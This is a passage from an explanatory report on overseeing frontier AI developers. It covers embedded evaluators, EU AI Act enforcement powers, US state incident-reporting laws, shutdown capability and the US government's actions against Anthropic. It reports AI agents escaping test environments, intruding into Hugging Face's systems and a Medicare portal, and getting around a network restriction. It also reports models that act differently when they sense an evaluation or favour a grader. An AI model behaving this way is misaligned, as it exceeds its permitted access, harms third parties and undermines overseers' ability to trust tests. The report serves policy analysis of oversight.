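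Balesni said the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that it suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. Wang warned that people still at OpenAI would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, though she did not link her own dismissal to evaluators in the same way.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in their public letter. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said the company remained committed to embedding outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The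 company has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. It may have good reasons not to, since employers usually keep such matters private.

The effect on evaluators does not depend entirely on who is right. An engineer at OpenAI who knows that the company dismissed METR's main contact, but doesn't know exactly what he did wrong, will probably say less to the next evaluator. A clear written rule about what employees may share would help, especially if it protected those who followed it. Korbak and his colleagues fear something worse, that OpenAI could use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, which counts against a complete break, but all three see its terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

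### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. More than 100 researchers and practitioners had already objected to some likely consequences of this in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to use several evaluators, give them the same access as highly privileged employees, and let them speak directly to the board. They also asked that evaluators be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, keep their funding after an unflattering report, and have no other significant business with the company they assess.

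Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses, and neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. These ties are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for evaluators, and Infobae's summary of the criteria includes financial and operational independence from the company. An Accenture partner may not want to be responsible for losing Anthropic as a client, even though the firm is large enough to survive the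 loss.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from AI companies. The companies do give it access to models and free computing. METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with their employees. Those ties are hard to avoid because the field has only a few dozen organisations, and the people who understand frontier models have often worked with or for the companies that build them.

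Evaluators also have less bargaining power because they depend on the company for access. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. Under the evaluators' own standard, at least 20 are often necessary. A larger budget wouldn't have given SecureBio more time, because OpenAI controlled access to the model.

Auditing in other industries offers a better test of whether it matters how auditors are paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and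 had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. AI companies could copy the central fund fairly easily. Random assignment would be harder because there are so few qualified evaluators, and repeating some of the measurements would mean giving a second team access. On 14 October, METR made a less demanding proposal, that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo partly meets the request for openness, but it seems to fall short on interviews because OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may speak to.

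### What happens if the company withdraws consent?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks and the banks can't remove them. In METR's pilot assessment of several AI companies in early 2026, by contrast, any company could withdraw partway through. The agreements gave companies no right to approve the overall public report, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

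An evaluator that loses its access inside the company can still announce that the company has ended the work and publish what its contract allows. It can keep testing released models as a paying customer, unless the company closes its account. Transluce could also complain to the Safety and Security Committee. These steps may be enough against a company that has just made a public promise and fears embarrassment. But a company that has decided to hide something serious might well prefer embarrassment to disclosure, particularly if it can blame a contract dispute or a security scare.

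Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants have a much stronger position. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employs them and has stationed them at plants since the late 1970s. Its regulations require a plant's owner to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The owners pay most of the NRC's budget through fees, but this needn't compromise the inspectors' independence, because an owner can't stop paying when it dislikes a finding. If an owner shuts the inspectors out, the NRC can fine it or suspend its licence.

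Even so, legal access does not guarantee that inspectors will notice a problem or that their superiors will act on it quickly. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Resident inspectors had been on site for years but had not noticed the corrosion. A few months earlier NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection, but the NRC let it keep running until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced that decision. The owner had also given the NRC false information.

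Apple's fight with a court-appointed monitor shows how much a company can resist while formally complying. In 2013, federal judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices. She appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to monitor its antitrust compliance for two years. Apple objected to his rate of $1,100 an hour and to his requests to interview senior executives and directors, and it asked the courts to suspend and then remove him. Bromwich told the court that Apple had given him far less access than he'd had in earlier monitoring jobs.

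Judge Cote refused to remove the monitor, and the appeals court left him in place. But the appeals court also confirmed that his task was to assess Apple's compliance policies and training, not to look for new violations. Apple's resistance had slowed his work and helped to define its limits. When the Justice Department recommended ending the monitorship in 2015, it said Apple's compliance programme had improved but that the company had never really cooperated with him. An embedded evaluator who met the same resistance would have had no judge to turn to, and Apple could have ended the contract.

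### When the model recognises the test

Evaluators with full access to a test still learn little if the system behaves differently outside it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from signals such as speed, steering and journey length. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test. Regulators tested the cars many times without noticing that it reduced the controls on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the US limit.

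Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They weren't looking for fraud, and the nonprofit that paid for the study had hoped to show how clean American diesels were. The researchers published their results in 2014. They didn't need Volkswagen's consent to run the tests because anyone could rent or borrow a car.

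AI models can also change their behaviour during a test, probably without any engineer having intended it, so good results may mainly show that a model has learned to pass. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its joint work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. The same research programme found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over requests from users or OpenAI's leadership. NPR reports that Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

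For AI, the closest equivalent to the West Virginia team's road tests is studying records of what models did in real work. As part of its pilot, Apollo will look for attempts at subversion during OpenAI's internal use of its models and check whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. Outsiders can't rent an internal-only model the way the West Virginia team could get a car, which is a strong argument for embedding evaluators.

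An instrument in the exhaust pipe measures the gas whatever the software does, but a model might behave well whenever it detects signs that someone will read the record. Evaluators would need records from work that gave the model no sign of an audit, but OpenAI decides which models and periods Apollo may examine.

Volkswagen responded to the road measurements by blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions for more than a year, and it recalled cars for a software update that did little good. It admitted the truth in September 2015, only after US and Californian regulators had made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without an explanation.

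## What can regulators order an AI company to do?

American regulators could press Volkswagen to tell the truth because it needed their approval to sell its 2016 diesels. An AI company needs no approval to release a general-purpose model in the European Union, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, has to act after the release. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that until August 2026 the Commission's AI Office could only talk to developers informally. Since 2 August, the office has been able to compel them.

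*General-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. Under Article 88 of the EU AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the rules for these models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, but for general-purpose models they can only ask the Commission to act.

### The EU's powers, from documents to withdrawal

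The Commission normally starts by asking for documents. Under Article 91 it can demand the technical documentation a company must already keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the company complies. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. If the company ignores the request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it for that alone.

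When the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate *systemic risks* (the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models), particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The article lets the Commission ask for access through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, specifies that the Commission may ask for the weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission may also make the company switch off any logging of the testers' activity. These powers go far beyond those of OpenAI's embedded evaluators.

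The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When choosing them, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, which could count against some of the people best able to do the work.

A company that refuses access risks another fine, but Articles 91 to 93 don't let officials enter a data centre and copy the model's weights. The AI Office can inspect premises and interview staff under Article 75a, which according to Mondaq applies to the AI systems under the office's own supervision. Those include systems that a company builds on its own model. Inspectors could presumably visit OpenAI about ChatGPT, but not about a model that OpenAI has never put into a product. Italian authorities can inspect without notice, but they can't use that power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, because only the Commission can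 enforce those.

Article 93 lets the Commission order a company to meet its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, although the text calls these orders requests. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern, so a company can delay such an order by delaying the evaluation. A company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can fine a company that disobeys an order.

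The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the company has broken the Act. This may be the easiest power to challenge in court, because the Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a company could argue that a temporary ban goes beyond that. The Act also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as conduct the Commission can fine, so any fine would probably have to be for the underlying breach.

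### Fines and court review

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20bn in turnover, that is $600m, which was too little to deter Tarnholm without the added threat of withdrawal. The cap also lags behind a fast-growing company's sales. If they triple in a year, 3 percent of last year's turnover is 1 percent of this year's.

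Article 101 gives the Commission the power to impose fines. It mentions periodic penalty payments, which would add up for as long as a company disobeyed, only in a sentence about how to set the amount. A company might therefore dispute a daily charge, though the Commission could probably fine it again for continuing to disobey.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the end of the offending conduct to impose the fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

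The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Under the EU treaties, an appeal doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless the company persuades a judge to suspend it. This matters most for a withdrawal order, because the company loses customers while the order stands. If the company has no money in Europe, the fine is also hard to collect.

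### The first requests

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026, when it sent two sets of information requests. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them three days earlier. One set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The other, about safety, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission did not identify the recipients, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

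The safety requests covered how companies secure their models, whether outside experts test them, and how companies monitor them after release. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic more closely in the autumn. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, the Commission says. On 6 November the Commission wrote to both companies again. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that it wanted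 to know how many incidents there had been, which of them had happened in Europe and which models were involved.

By December the Commission had done no more than question Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

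The AI Office is small for this work. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts its staff at around 125. Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figures are hard to reconcile, particularly since the Commission announced 38 additional staff in July, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Either way, probably only a few dozen of the staff could competently test a frontier model. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office has far too few staff for the risks.

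The EU has also had trouble getting access to models. It spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June to share it, and US export controls made the process harder, The Next Web reports. The Commission can now fine a company that refuses access. But an American company given contradictory orders by Brussels and Washington would probably disobey Brussels.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

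The summer's incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission disagrees. An official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources also argue that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

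The official's reading makes sense as policy, because an attack does the same damage whether or not the attacking model is for sale. The legal basis for this reading is less secure. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose. An accidental escape hardly fits that definition, so a court could well side with the companies.

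Even if the Commission won the argument, it would have less power than it needs. On the official's reading, the Act applies to an unreleased model only after it has escaped, so the AI Office could punish a company for a badly sealed test environment but might have no right to inspect it before an escape.

### What do American states require?

California and New York have passed laws that mainly require developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report incidents. Neither law has an equivalent of Article 93, which lets a regulator order a model off the market.

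| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who can seek or impose a penalty | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
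| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

California's penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500m, so a single violation costs at most 0.2 percent of revenue. Suppose Tarnholm would lose $10m in business if it reported an incident. By the earlier formula, a $1m penalty makes reporting worthwhile only if the chance of discovery exceeds about 91 percent. The scandal of a discovered cover-up might deter the company more than the fine would.

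Members of the public can't sue under either law, but California lets employees sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger. California's legislature removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 before passing it. Illinois addresses audits in its own law, SB 315.

The definition of an incident may limit these laws even more than the size of the penalties does. In California, losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore conclude that it need not report an agent that broke into another firm's servers but hurt nobody.

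### Promises and bills in Washington

The federal government relies mostly on promises from AI companies. In a voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called its principles "morally binding", according to MeriTalk, but no official can order a signatory to keep to the accord. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, might treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would first have to show that the promise was definite enough to mislead anyone.

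Clayton said the Super Intelligence Force was considering a firmer measure, mandatory incident reports. One reason Clayton gave was that Anthropic agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The force's recommendations are due by 1 February 2027, and companies can ignore them until Congress or an agency turns them into rules.

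The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would override state AI laws only where they are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

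The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but their roughly 260 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate will be well short of the two-thirds needed in each to override a presidential veto.

The AI Kill Switch Act is also only a proposal. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes the idea behind it, that developers should have the means to suspend or shut down their models when they face severe risks.

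### Who tells the regulator?

In June 2026 OpenAI's AI agents gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after it happened.

OpenAI knew about the incident for between ten days and six weeks of that delay. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have shortened this part, if the incident had counted as reportable and the company had been required to tell foreign governments. No reporting deadline would have shortened the time before August, because such deadlines usually start when the company discovers the incident. A company that monitors its agents badly discovers fewer incidents and has less to report. Heavy penalties for late reports could make this worse by giving companies a reason not to look for incidents. Regulators can counter this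 by separately requiring companies to monitor their agents and keep logs, and by checking that they do so even when no company has reported an incident.

Virkkunen described the same difficulty in Lisbon in November. She said the Commission had received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but still had no overall picture, because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

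The EU has opened two other channels. Employees can use a confidential whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer through the process described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Both should help expose deliberate concealment, but they do less when the developer has noticed nothing, because employees can't report an incident that nobody at the company has seen, and business customers don't see what a model does in internal tests.

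Victims may notice an attack first. In July Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. But Hugging Face is a technology company with security staff. A small hospital or local council might never notice an intrusion, let alone work out whose agent was responsible.

### Can the company obey a shutdown order?

A company can't find and stop every copy of a harmful AI system until it knows which system is causing the harm. For several days in July, OpenAI didn't know this. If a regulator had ordered it to stop the attacking agents, the order would have reached the right company, but its engineers wouldn't have known which agents to stop. They could have switched off everything, but that would have seriously disrupted customers who had nothing to do with the attack.

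In September OpenAI noticed that an agent had got around a network restriction during training. It stopped the training run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools. The company knew which run to stop, so an order to shut it down would probably have worked, although OpenAI acted without one.

Legislators can require in advance that an AI system can be shut down. The AI Act requires that the people who oversee *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants, be able to stop them safely. But the EU has postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The requirement also doesn't cover general-purpose models as such.

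In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a broader duty. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown," stopping training and every copy of the model under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains no such duty.

The European Commission already has some of the powers it would need. It could ask for a company's shutdown plan under Article 91 and, if an evaluation raised serious concern about a model, demand a working shutdown procedure under Article 93. A written plan would be weak evidence that the company could carry it out. A regulator would learn more from a drill, in which it picks a model without warning, has the staff shut down every copy, and then checks the cloud provider's records for any that are still running. Customers would object if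 the drill interrupted their service, so it would make sense to start with models that only the company's own staff use, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

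## What happened when the US government acted against Anthropic?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within a day the company had switched both off for every customer, a real case of what a shutdown drill would rehearse. Three months earlier, Anthropic had refused a demand from the Pentagon, lost military business over it and sued. The company objected to both the restriction and the demand, but complied only with the restriction.

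### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the order, signed by commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21pm Eastern time on a Friday. Lutnick told the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

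Lutnick used an *"is informed" letter*, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs an export licence for a particular item without first writing a general regulation. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, he relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the other concerns exports that could help a foreign country's military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), described applying export controls to AI models, and to accessing them, as unprecedented.

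Anthropic had to work out the reason for the directive itself. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said it understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak* for Fable 5, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the report came from a researcher at Amazon, and Amazon's chief executive passed it to the government. Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Lutnick's letter offered no evidence against which to check Anthropic's account.

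### Why a partial ban stopped the whole service

Lutnick had not forbidden Americans to use the models. But export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a *deemed export*, so a German engineer needed a licence whether in California or Berlin. AI companies usually know how a customer pays and roughly where they are, but not their citizenship. Many customers also build the models into products for their own users, whom Anthropic never deals with. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

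Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they need nationality-based access controls. Anthropic might have kept the service running for Americans if it had already had such controls, but it could hardly have collected proof of nationality from hundreds of millions of people in one evening.

Reddie notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably because it affected American customers too. A cautious company would probably have done the same without that motive, since giving any foreigner access by mistake could be a violation.

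It is also unclear whether export law covers this kind of access. Export controls traditionally apply to something that crosses a border, but the weights of a hosted model stay on American servers, and a user abroad receives only its answers. Anthropic could have made that argument in court, but it obeyed the order and objected in public.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic objected to the standard for recalling a model more than to the government's power to do so. It suspects that no company can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases by every frontier developer. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

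On 18 June members of Congress questioned what they called a significant new use of export-control powers, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, made up of major US firms and government agencies, and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5, the model with the reported jailbreak, remained unavailable.

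Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models, Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Outsiders can't tell from Lutnick's wording what Anthropic has to do or what happens if it doesn't. They also can't tell whether the models had become safer in 18 days or officials had overestimated the danger.

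Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). His reading of the law is open to challenge, because the section Lutnick cited provides for several departments, including Defense and State, to identify the relevant emerging technologies together.

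### What made compliance so fast?

Anthropic is an American company, so American courts can reach its managers and money. The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Executives may take that threat more seriously than a fine that shareholders would pay.

Because Anthropic hosted both models, it had no downloaded copies to recall. Anyone with an account could see whether the service was still running, so detection was almost certain, and πβ in the earlier deterrence condition was close to 1 even without inspectors. But an outsider would have struggled to find out whether a foreign employee was still using Mythos 5 at the office.

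Anthropic also gave up fairly little by obeying. It called the order a misunderstanding and expected to restore access soon, which it did. It would have lost far more under an order to delete the weights or stop training a successor, so its behavior in June is weak evidence of how it would respond to such an order.

### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal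 autonomous warfare, and it argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Both restrictions were promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, nevertheless objected to giving a supplier what he called a veto over military operations.

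On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on the 27th to lift the restrictions on Claude. He said that if it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without them. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

At 3:47 the next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the label and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google both work for the military and rent servers to Anthropic, so the announcement, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from the computers it runs on.

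The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. By then several agencies had already cut off Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and the government did not dispute the figure in court.

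### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March, one before Lin in San Francisco and one before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The descriptions of the statute in the Washington case and that court's view on retaliation come from PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

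| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks all the measures for now | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: label and wider bans unlawful | 25 September: label upheld, 2–1 |
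| Retaliation | Government punished Anthropic for public criticism | Government acted because Anthropic refused its terms |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in San Francisco, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

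The courts also emphasised different facts. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Lin found that the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government later dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and he thought it reasonable to fear that the company might add more.

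Both findings can be true, because a supplier that can't switch off its current model still decides how to train the next one. The Pentagon tests every new version before using it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why that wouldn't be enough. Tests can miss a refusal that occurs only in rare situations, so the fear has some basis. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

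The two views on retaliation are harder to reconcile. Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth formally approved the label, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. This is weaker evidence of a pretext, because replacing software during a war takes time even if the military distrusts the supplier.

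OpenAI's position makes the Washington court's explanation less convincing. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon accepted essentially the same limits from a rival, Anthropic's refusal of its terms can't fully explain the label. OpenAI's contracts may still leave the Pentagon more discretion than Anthropic's limits would, but OpenAI's summary is too short to tell.

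The government also has a good argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he worries that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a sound reason to change suppliers, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. It doesn't explain why a defence contractor should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work.

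### The position in December

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The request was apparently still pending at the start of December.

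For now, the label keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, but it doesn't bar other agencies from using Anthropic's products. Even if Anthropic wins, it might not get the military business back soon. In September the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

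On 20 November Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader list than the two limits in Lin's account. Anthropic had listed its shares the day before at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

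The Pentagon withdrew its business, but Anthropic kept both limits. The company could afford to lose one customer, and Lin blocked the wider bans within a month. Refusing to sell on the Pentagon's terms was also not a crime, whereas defying Lutnick in June would have risked prosecution.

### The request to OpenAI

The White House took a softer approach with OpenAI and asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI did so but objected to making the process permanent.

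Requests are convenient for a government because they need no statute and give courts no order to review. They work as long as the company is willing to help or fears the consequences of refusing. After the action against Anthropic, other developers may find it hard to tell a request from an order.

In July, OpenAI's head of global affairs backed federal tests of advanced models, possibly run by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order of 2 June had already provided for voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency. With agreed tests, a company would at least know in advance what it has to pass.

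### Control over AI, or a way to punish critics?

The June order is good evidence that the US government can stop a hosted American model very quickly, probably much faster than the European Commission could. But Anthropic chose to obey, so the case doesn't show what Commerce could have done if the company had refused.

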